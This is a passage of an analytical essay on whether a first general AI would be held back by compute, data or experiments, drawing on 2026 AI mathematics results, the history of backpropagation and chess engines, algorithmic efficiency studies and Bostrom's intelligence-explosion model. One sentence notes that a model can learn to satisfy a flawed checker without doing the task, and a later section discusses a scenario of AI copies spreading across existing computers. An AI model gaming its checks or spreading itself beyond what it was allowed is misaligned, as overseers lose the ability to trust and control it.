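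Neither program received any information about good play from outside. The result of every practice game followed from the rules and the program's own random choices. For a game like this, $I^*$ (the least information the system needs) is about a page of text, and the main limit is compute. AlphaZero used about 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its practice games.

Language models can practise in a similar way on tasks whose answers a program can check. In one common method, the model makes, say, 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and the program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so training makes the right attempts more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. No human has to show the model how to solve the problem, and its solution may be one that no human would have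 written.

If all 16 attempts fail, however, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts, and can improve from there. One that would succeed once in a billion has practically no chance of improving until it has learned from easier problems. Recorded knowledge helps most in such cases, because a model can imitate human solutions until it succeeds occasionally, and then improve further through practice. A model can also learn to satisfy a flawed checker without doing the task.

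### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the best place to test whether a system can go beyond what people know, because an open problem has no human solution to copy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten problems, found by a version of a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The text the model generated to find them would have cost customers about $2,000 in total.

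A much larger release followed on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the 722 papers covered 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of one sign error. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this compute cost $100 to $1,000, and break the results down as follows.

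| | Share of the 372 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 63% | about 234 |
| Solution of special cases | 27% | about 100 |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% | about 156 |
| Counterexample | 21% | 78 |

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The last row matters because a clever search through many cases can sometimes find a counterexample, while a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once. Most of the results were general.

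One paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. The October paper rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. This means the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most about $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to about $x^{1/2}$. For primes of up to 80 digits, the bound is about $10^{70}$, compared with about $10^{40}$ under the full hypothesis.

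The full proof came about six weeks later. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules of the proof passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and argues that nothing like it had happened before in science.

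So a system's results in mathematics can go beyond the knowledge in its training data, but that doesn't mean it could do without the data. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his favourite trick, along with two papers that use it, in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Leech and colleagues note that the zeta paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. The models were trained on the literature of every branch of mathematics and could combine ideas from it in ways that specialists had missed. Nobody has shown that a system could get this far from the axioms alone, the way AlphaZero did from the rules of chess.

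The model also failed on most of the problems it tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000, so the model fully solved roughly 6 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five models on a fixed set of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model a budget of $300 per problem. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of them, or 3 per cent. A larger budget or a better model would presumably solve more, but some questions cannot be answered by any amount of thought. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a whole-number solution.

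It is also unclear how much these proofs help with anything else. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. He mentions a faster method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. According to the formula, the method would save less than a trillionth of the work on a trillion numbers.

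### Waiting for an experiment

If two theories fit everything on record and differ only about something nobody has measured, reading and thinking can't settle which is right. A clever system can choose its experiments well, but it still has to wait for each result. An experiment with two possible outcomes at best halves the list of candidate theories, so picking one out of a million takes at least 20 such experiments, while a clumsy researcher might need thousands.

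Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, shows how long that can take. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug would act on and to design the molecule. By early 2021, about 18 months after starting the search, it had a candidate for laboratory and animal tests. The results of the first trial to look for signs of effectiveness appeared in June 2025. In that trial, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 less. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials still have to establish whether the drug works.

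If an AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, it would have saved at most 18 months out of about six years. It could have saved more time by picking doses better or finding patients faster, but it could not have shortened the twelve weeks of treatment.

People disagree about how far simulation can replace experiments. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee granted that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but said somebody would still have to build and test it. One reply was that, with enough computing power, a simulation could in principle replace the test. Lee answered that any simulation of something so complicated has to simplify, and only a physical test can show whether the simplifications were safe. A reader then objected that engineers simulate skyscrapers and get them right the first time,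 even when the design is new.

The reader's point about skyscrapers is a good one, but it depends on earlier tests. Engineers have spent generations loading steel and concrete to the breaking point, and a new tower mostly combines materials whose behaviour is on record. The first general AI could use those records too, and might need very few new tests in mature branches of engineering. No comparable record exists for a new molecule in a human body, and a simulation can't supply one.

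Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. It is scattered across a company or an industry, and workers couldn't put some of it into words. A system would have to get it by asking and watching people, probably not much faster than a new employee could. This is one source of the 2026 dispute over training data for ordinary jobs. Lee thought staff would become suspicious of a stranger who asked oddly specific questions, but a reader replied that large organisations aren't very good at spotting phishing emails.

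### Customers and chaos

Whether a new page will sell more for an online shop depends on decisions its customers haven't made yet. A system that had read every published marketing study could estimate their response from similar cases, probably better than most managers could, but the shop would still have to show people the page to be sure. If 5 per cent of visitors buy something now, reliably detecting a rise to 5.5 per cent takes about 32,000 visitors for each version of the page, old and new. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need about two months, however intelligent its software is.

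People also react to predictions. If a shop announces that a toy will sell out by December, parents buy it in October. A forecaster can allow for this, but competitors and regulators will make their own forecasts, perhaps with equally good AI.

Chaos sets a stricter limit, which applies even when the rules are perfectly known. One chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then repeats those four numbers forever. Starting from 0.300001 gives a sequence that agrees with the first to two decimal places for 12 steps. But the gap doubles at every step, and after 18 steps the first sequence is at 0.2 and the second is at about 0.46. Someone who had measured the starting number to only five decimal places couldn't have told which of the two to expect.

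In general, if errors double every $t_d$, the starting error is $\delta$ and the largest acceptable error is $\Delta$, a forecast is useful for a time

$$T = t_d \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because of the logarithm, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten doublings of the error. An intelligent system can find the rule and make the best use of the measurements, but it can't supply decimal places that nobody measured. The weather is more complicated than this example, but it amplifies small errors in a similar way, so no system will forecast whether it rains in Paris on a particular afternoon next year.

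Chaos doesn't stop a first system from being better than human experts, because they can't make long forecasts of chaotic events either. Averages, such as the usual rainfall in April, often remain predictable even when individual events aren't. A system that can keep correcting its course also doesn't need a long forecast, just as a cyclist doesn't need to predict every wobble before setting off.

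### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can test what follows from recorded knowledge by training a model only on text from before a discovery and then asking it for the discovery. A model with a 1913 cut-off, for example, would have Mercury's orbit and Einstein's early papers, but not general relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text.

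According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie is one of the largest historical language models, with 13 billion parameters and training data of 260 billion tokens from English books, newspapers, patents and other documents. Its makers read the scanned pages with older text-recognition software, because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into historical text. They then measured how poorly the model predicted short descriptions of historical events. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* quotes their report that this error rises after the cut-off, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar test on 2,344 events, in which the prediction error of historical models starts to rise around their cut-off dates and stays higher afterwards.

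This is roughly what we would expect if history depends heavily on human choices and on accidents that no library records. We can infer little from it about scientific discovery. Some of the surprise may also come from new words and names, which would be hard for a model to predict even if it had predicted the events.

None of these results shows a model making a major discovery from old text, but a failure to make one would be weak evidence. By the usual rule of thumb, Talkie took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations to train, less than 1/2,000 of the data-centre run described earlier. There may not be enough old text to do much better. *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026) describes a model trained on 28,035 Victorian books, which contained only about 2.93 billion tokens, or about 1/5,000 of what Llama 3.1 was trained on.

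A success would be more informative, provided that the answer hadn't leaked into the training text or the question. A modern preface to an old book could be enough to leak it. Anyone who asks a 1913 model whether gravity might be the curvature of space has already done much of Einstein's work. Help can also come after the model answers. If it proposes a thousand theories and a physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has supplied about ten bits of the answer. A fairer test would have the model work out each theory's prediction for Mercury's orbit and choose a theory itself.

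The 2026 results in mathematics avoid most of these problems. Nobody had the answers, so they couldn't leak into the training data, and Lean can check a proof without a known proof to compare it with. Models trained only on old text would be most useful in the sciences, where no such checker exists.

### How far recorded knowledge would take a first system

If the team has a good algorithm and enough compute, the work that algorithm could master from records depends mostly on where the missing information is.

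| Work | What it could do from records | What it would have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New theorems, with proofs that a computer can check | More compute |
| Programming | Software with a clear specification and good tests | What users turn out to want |
| Theoretical physics | Theories that explain measurements already in print | Measurements that could tell rival theories apart |
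| Medicine | Diagnosis from published cases, and promising new molecules | Clinical trials |
| Management | Contracts, accounts and plans based on similar firms | Unwritten knowledge and customers' decisions |

The designers' information therefore does not limit a system's capability in every field. In mathematics and much of programming, a first system could pass the best experts without learning anything new about the world. In medicine it would have to wait for trials, as doctors do. It would know no more than they do about an untested drug, but it could still be a better doctor because it had read about every tested one. It would do worse in a factory, where the manager knows from experience which machine jams in damp weather and which supplier lies about delivery dates.

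## What happened when earlier learning algorithms first worked

Several learning algorithms worked before their designers had the storage, information or compute to get much out of them. That is the situation in the argument, so their history is a rough test of its five premises.

### Backpropagation before and after 2012

Backpropagation is the method microgpt uses to correct its parameters by working backwards from an error. Several research groups discovered it independently, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Hinton told Communications of the ACM that programmers had until then chosen by hand which features a program should look at, and the program learned only how much weight to give each one. Backpropagation can train several layers of a network at once, so the network can find its own features, starting from the brightness of single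 pixels.

The method was general, but for a long time its results were modest. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that networks with many layers should have given the best results but were the hardest to train. They write that deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Many researchers had wrongly concluded that nobody could train such a network from random starting values.

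AlexNet, a neural network built in 2012, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, the right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training took five or six days on two gaming graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each. That memory was one of the main limits on the network's size, and the team expected faster cards and larger datasets alone to improve the results. The photographs had also been hard to get. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how a mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on the ImageNet collection, that she had taken the idea "way too far".

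Backpropagation worked for about 26 years before it dominated image recognition. But besides having more resources, AlexNet used newer methods, including a simpler function inside each artificial neuron that made training several times faster. To find out how much the resources mattered, we need to vary them while keeping the methods the same.

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network by Yann LeCun and colleagues for reading handwritten zip code digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 tiny images. The original training run took three days on a workstation, and Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he made substitutes from a later collection, which is probably one reason his copy did slightly better. He then added modern methods one after another, and separately tried more data.

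| Version | Digits misread in the test |
|---|---|
| LeCun's network, 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 4.09% |
| With a modern way of scoring errors | 4.38% |
| And a modern way of adjusting parameters | 3.59% |
| And slightly shifted copies of the images | 2.19% |
| And dropout (switching off random neurons in training), with a simpler neuron function | 1.59% |
| Karpathy's copy with 50,000 images and no modern methods | 2.74% |
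| Modern methods and 50,000 images | 1.25% |

Better methods developed over 33 years removed about 60 per cent of the errors, and seven times as much data removed about a third. But the modern methods nearly quadrupled the training time, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989. The run with more data made 100 passes through 50,000 images, so it processed about 30 times as many examples as the original run. That would have taken the old workstation three months.

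Karpathy did not train a larger network, so the experiment does not show what error rate extra compute alone would have achieved. He thought that any further large gain would require a larger network, and that in 1989 he would have got stuck without a bigger computer. Many later inventions would not have helped him, because they mostly keep very large networks stable during training. The workstation performed roughly 250,000 operations a second on this task. At that speed, the roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations used to train AlexNet would have taken more than 60,000 years.

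This supports premises 2 to 5 fairly well for one algorithm. The designers had a method that would eventually do far more, but they lacked the resources to show it and could not have bought them in 1989 at any price. A team that discovered a new algorithm today could buy those resources.

### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess is a more favourable example of what software can do by itself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with fairly simple software and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He ran 10,000 games in which the program Stockfish 8 played slowed-down versions of itself and older programs. He imitated an old computer by limiting how many positions the program could examine.

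Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 million instructions a second, and a 486 desktop from 1994 could run about 70 million. With today's software, an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov three years before a supercomputer did. On a typical 1997 desktop, Stockfish would have been rated about 3,000. Hippke estimates that modern software is worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

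The advantage shrinks on the slowest machines, because a computer that can examine only a few positions plays badly with any software. It shrinks most for the newest kind of program, which uses a neural network. Such programs, including AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, can beat conventional ones on modern hardware, but on a 1990s processor Leela needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000. Which algorithm is better can therefore depend on how powerful the computer is.

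Hippke did not use a real 486, and he left the memory at its modern size. The memory size probably matters little in chess. In a later experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he notes that the memory for storing positions during a search affects the rating by only a few points. Even 140 terabytes of precomputed endings add only about 50 points, enough to score 57 per cent against an otherwise equal opponent. But a chess program can work out nearly everything it needs from the rules, so we can't infer much from this about a system that needs medical knowledge.

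The later experiment also found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good desktop processors had become about eight times faster. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the improvement and software the rest. An older survey by the researcher Katja Grace covered several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), she judged the gains from algorithms to be 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. She warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, since people notice and measure the fields that move fast.

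The 1994 result is the strongest evidence in this history that the algorithm is the hard part. It shows that desktop PCs were powerful enough to play champion-level chess before anyone knew how to program them to do it. But Stockfish 8 is a mature program, and the first chess programs were nothing like it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. A team with only the first version of the software would have needed far more computing power than a 1994 PC to match a champion, even though that PC was enough for the finished version.

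### Language models from 2017 to 2026

Before 2017, most language programs used a network called an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer can relate each word directly to any other, and it can process a whole passage at once during training. Google's first transformer translated better than competing systems. Later developers kept the basic design and added to it.

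| Year | System | What its developers added | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The transformer | Direct links between words | Translate |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | Practice at predicting the next word in about 7,000 books | Classify and compare texts, after extra training for each task |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 13 times the parameters, and 8 million web pages | Write passable paragraphs |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Over 100 times the parameters | Pick up a task from a few examples |
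| 2022 | ChatGPT | Training on people's ratings of its answers | Follow instructions and hold a conversation |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | More compute, and pictures as input | Pass many professional exams |
| 2024 | o1 | Practice on problems with checkable answers, and long reasoning before each answer | Solve competition problems in mathematics and programming |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Much more of the same, with tools and longer working memory | Solve some open problems in mathematics |

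In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Progress from a translation program to that score took nine years, and the early systems in the table were weak by any standard for general AI.

More storage, text and compute account for much of the difference, but not all of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models such as o1. Their training included practice on checkable problems, which was a new idea. This would probably have been useless in 2019, because GPT-2 would have failed nearly every attempt, but it became useful once scale had produced a good enough model.

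Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy matched its score on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests with a model that cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests one way to split that factor: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. These numbers are guesses, chosen so that they multiply to 600. Still, the factor for data is plausible, since GPT-2 learned from pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and Karpathy's model learned from a carefully selected collection of educational text.

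### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Forecasters often assume that better algorithms make everyone's compute steadily more efficient by the same factor. One widely used estimate is that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that were true at every scale, a small team using 2023 methods could match a 2012 team that had 22,000 times as much compute.

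Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by removing one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 because their effects overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements the researchers could not test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

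The missing gains appeared when they increased the compute. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for an old algorithm and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for a new one, where $C$ is compute. The new algorithm matches the old one with $C/f(C)$ operations, where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain $f$ is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, $f$ grows with compute. For example, with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain four times as large, even though neither algorithm has changed.

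The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute account for 88 per cent of the total. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32 that ordinary improvement in chips would give over ten years.

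The exact numbers are unreliable. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, and a small error in an exponent would change them a lot. Few people have worked out how best to scale up an LSTM, so LSTMs may look worse than they are. A factor of 6.5 also remains between 3,360 and the headline figure. The general pattern seems more reliable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which another major improvement, the mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parts for each word), also helps more at larger scale.

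A good algorithm therefore achieves less on small hardware than the headline suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them, so even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would not raise capability until more chips were available. The discoverers might also not recognise what they have, because a method of this kind can look like a minor improvement, or even a step backwards, when tested on a small computer.

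But the amount of computation that counts as "small" has grown. The AI chip in the earlier table can perform the 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds. In two weeks, it can perform about 20 times as many operations as Google used to train its largest translation model in 2017. A team with one such chip can therefore work well above the scale at which transformers proved useful, but nobody knows whether that scale would be enough for an unknown algorithm.

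Some of the gain may come from better data instead of better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that much of what forecasters credit to algorithms is due to better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer for improvements in both algorithms and data. This strengthens premise 3, because a team that found a better algorithm would not automatically have the better data.

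The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a particular level of capability will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. This is the rate at which others catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. They can train small models on the answers of large ones, but whoever builds the first system of a new kind has no better model to copy.

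### Byrnes's case that the next algorithm will differ

Byrnes accepts most of what Gundlach and colleagues found, and uses it to argue for a sudden jump in capability. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, better core algorithms have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. To him this suggests that researchers quickly get close to the best that their hardware and data allow, rather than spending thousands of person-years finding a huge number of improvements to a new method. If Byrnes is right, a new kind of AI would need little further research once it began to do anything impressive. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years.

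This argument has a gap, because a system that quickly gets close to the limit set by its hardware and data is highly capable only if that limit is high. The transformer's designers may well have come close to the best that 2017 hardware and data allowed, but they had built a translation program.

Byrnes has two reasons to think the first working general AI algorithm would be highly capable. He expects the next kind of AI to depend less on training data for its abilities than language models do, and he expects it to need very little compute, perhaps one gaming graphics card even for training from scratch. That would be less than a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. The record of language models can't refute this view, which concerns an algorithm with a different relation between compute and performance, but it doesn't support the view either.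 Backpropagation was also once a new kind of algorithm, and it needed more data and compute than its inventors had. The evidence for Byrnes's view is how little text people need to learn from.

Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential seldom make sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also says that the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote, might turn out to have a simple proof even though people had looked for one for so long. The Lean proof that Maier describes, which Alpöge later found with Claude, is extremely long. That doesn't help Byrnes's case much, although a formal proof can be far longer than the idea behind it.

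Cannell draws the opposite lesson from the history of software. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes how video game programmers reached the limits of each new generation of hardware within a few years and then needed the next generation to go further. Even a very clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari console. Cannell and Byrnes agree that software soon catches up with hardware, but they disagree about whether today's software belongs to the best family of algorithms. Cannell thinks it does, because evolution and human researchers have both searched widely and arrived at similar networks. But researchers have been searching for a fairly short time, and nobody yet knows how the cortex learns, so Byrnes may still be right.

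### How often technologies arrive far ahead of the trend

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends across all kinds of technology. It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years. In 12 of the trends it found at least one clear jump of more than a century, and ten events caused these jumps. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general should be lower. AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although that trend was based on only two years of contests. The best chess programs made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

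Some of the ten jumps still left the technology limited. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which sent a 98-word message in 16 hours in 1858. The fastest ships took over a week, so the cable was much faster for short messages, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later.

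Steady progress can also produce a sudden jump in usefulness when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further year after year, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the best liners. An AI that improves steadily but is of little use until it can finish a whole job without help could likewise appear to observers to leap ahead, even though its developers had expected it for years.

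The standard exception is the atomic bomb. For a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram had stayed between about half and twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times, equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace lists several features that may explain the jump, including a new source of energy, an enormous budget and late discovery. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that the bomb was already worth building by the time anybody realised it was possible. The same could well be true of an undiscovered AI algorithm.

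The nuclear bomb was not a leap in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton. The data are thin, but they fit a suggestion in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hardest for improvements there. One reader discussing *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that anyone free to choose the measure and the period can make a historic jump disappear. That warning is fair, and it applies equally to people who want to find a jump.

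The rate among ships, bridges and explosives is also weak evidence about AI because none of those inventions could help design its successor, while a general AI might.

The bomb suggests another effect a shortage could have. About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget went on factories and on producing uranium and plutonium, so its designers were very short of material. Because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the shortage delayed the first bomb but did not make it weak. It was thousands of times as powerful as any bomb before it. Language models have mostly behaved differently, since a small one still runs but makes more mistakes. Practice on checkable problems is closer to the bomb, since it doesn't improve a model that never succeeds. If a general algorithm had a threshold like this, a lack of compute would delay the first working system, but that system could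 be strong from the start.

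## Whether enough hardware and recorded knowledge would already be waiting

The Manhattan Project had to make its own enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody had a stock of either. An AI developer would start in a better position, since the world already has large data centres and trillions of words of text. Premise 4 is that the first designers would still not have enough storage and information at hand.

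AI researchers use the word "overhang" for existing hardware or recorded knowledge that a new algorithm could use at once. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, if there is already enough hardware to run many powerful systems when somebody writes the software, one such system will probably become many almost immediately. If the software comes before cheap hardware, the first system will be expensive and powerful AI will stay rare for a while.

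### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used overhangs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to explain why an AI might improve very quickly once it reached human level. He started with a simple formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort that people and machines put into improving it, weighted by skill, and $R$ is the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, describes the formula as true by definition. Nobody has a unit for any of the three quantities, so the formula predicts nothing without assumptions about how effort and resistance change.

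How fast intelligence grows depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that $O = I$. Its intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, if resistance stays constant, but only at a constant rate if resistance rises in proportion to intelligence.

In Bostrom's most dramatic example, resistance falls as intelligence rises ($R = 1/I$), and people's efforts alone double the system's intelligence every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as much as they do, the next three doublings take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months, and intelligence in the model becomes infinite within 18 months, though physical limits would stop the growth before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on this kind of feedback, finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

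The feedback is weak until the AI does a large share of the work. The reading group's notes give the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working day searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

Bostrom also expects effort to rise once a system reaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers. The organiser of the reading group compared this with renewable energy, where government research funding rose steeply in the early 1980s but measures of technical progress showed surprisingly little relationship to funding. This is only one example from another field, but it is a reason not to assume that more effort always brings proportionally faster progress.

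Overhangs enter the formula through $R$. If more computers would make a working program better, its owner can improve it just by buying them. Bostrom estimated that a system running on one PC could grow by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, while one that already needed a supercomputer would be far more expensive to enlarge.

Existing text could lower resistance in the same way. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. It might master the Library of Congress within a few weeks, and would then know far more than any human. It would also need enough memory to keep what it read. Getting the text is easy by comparison, since 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard disks.

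### How many copies a data centre could run

Suppose the first general system needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to think at human speed. The AI chip in the earlier table sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, so it could run four copies. A data centre with 100,000 such chips, which is large but not the largest today, could run 400,000.

*Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a scenario in which copies spread across existing computers until they quickly outnumber people. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, outnumbering people would take about two billion AI chips, or 20,000 of these data centres. The present overhang would therefore give the first system only as many workers as a very large company, though that is still a lot for a system that might have started on one machine.

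The number of copies depends heavily on how much processing power each one is assumed to need. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, reviewed several widely differing estimates of the brain's processing power. If the system needed 10¹⁷ operations a second, the same data centre could run only 400 copies.

The number of copies that could run may depend on memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed. If Cannell is right that a brain-like system would need to move 10¹⁴ bytes through memory every second, and each AI chip reads roughly three terabytes a second, one copy would need about 30 chips. The data centre could then run about 3,000 copies.

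Extra copies don't necessarily make a system more capable in the sense used here. A hundred thousand mediocre physicists could do a lot of work without any of them coming up with relativity. Bostrom says that more hardware can clearly give a system more copies or more speed, but that it is less obvious how far more hardware can improve the quality of the system's thinking. For a learning algorithm, the most direct way to improve that quality is to train a larger version, which requires hardware for training as well as for running.

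### Only if the algorithm comes last

A hardware overhang can exist only if the algorithm is the last thing missing. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from several AI researchers' argument that hardware as powerful as the brain will become cheap, that software will follow within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. Anders Sandberg's blog post about their talk on the subject, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains what follows if the software takes longer.

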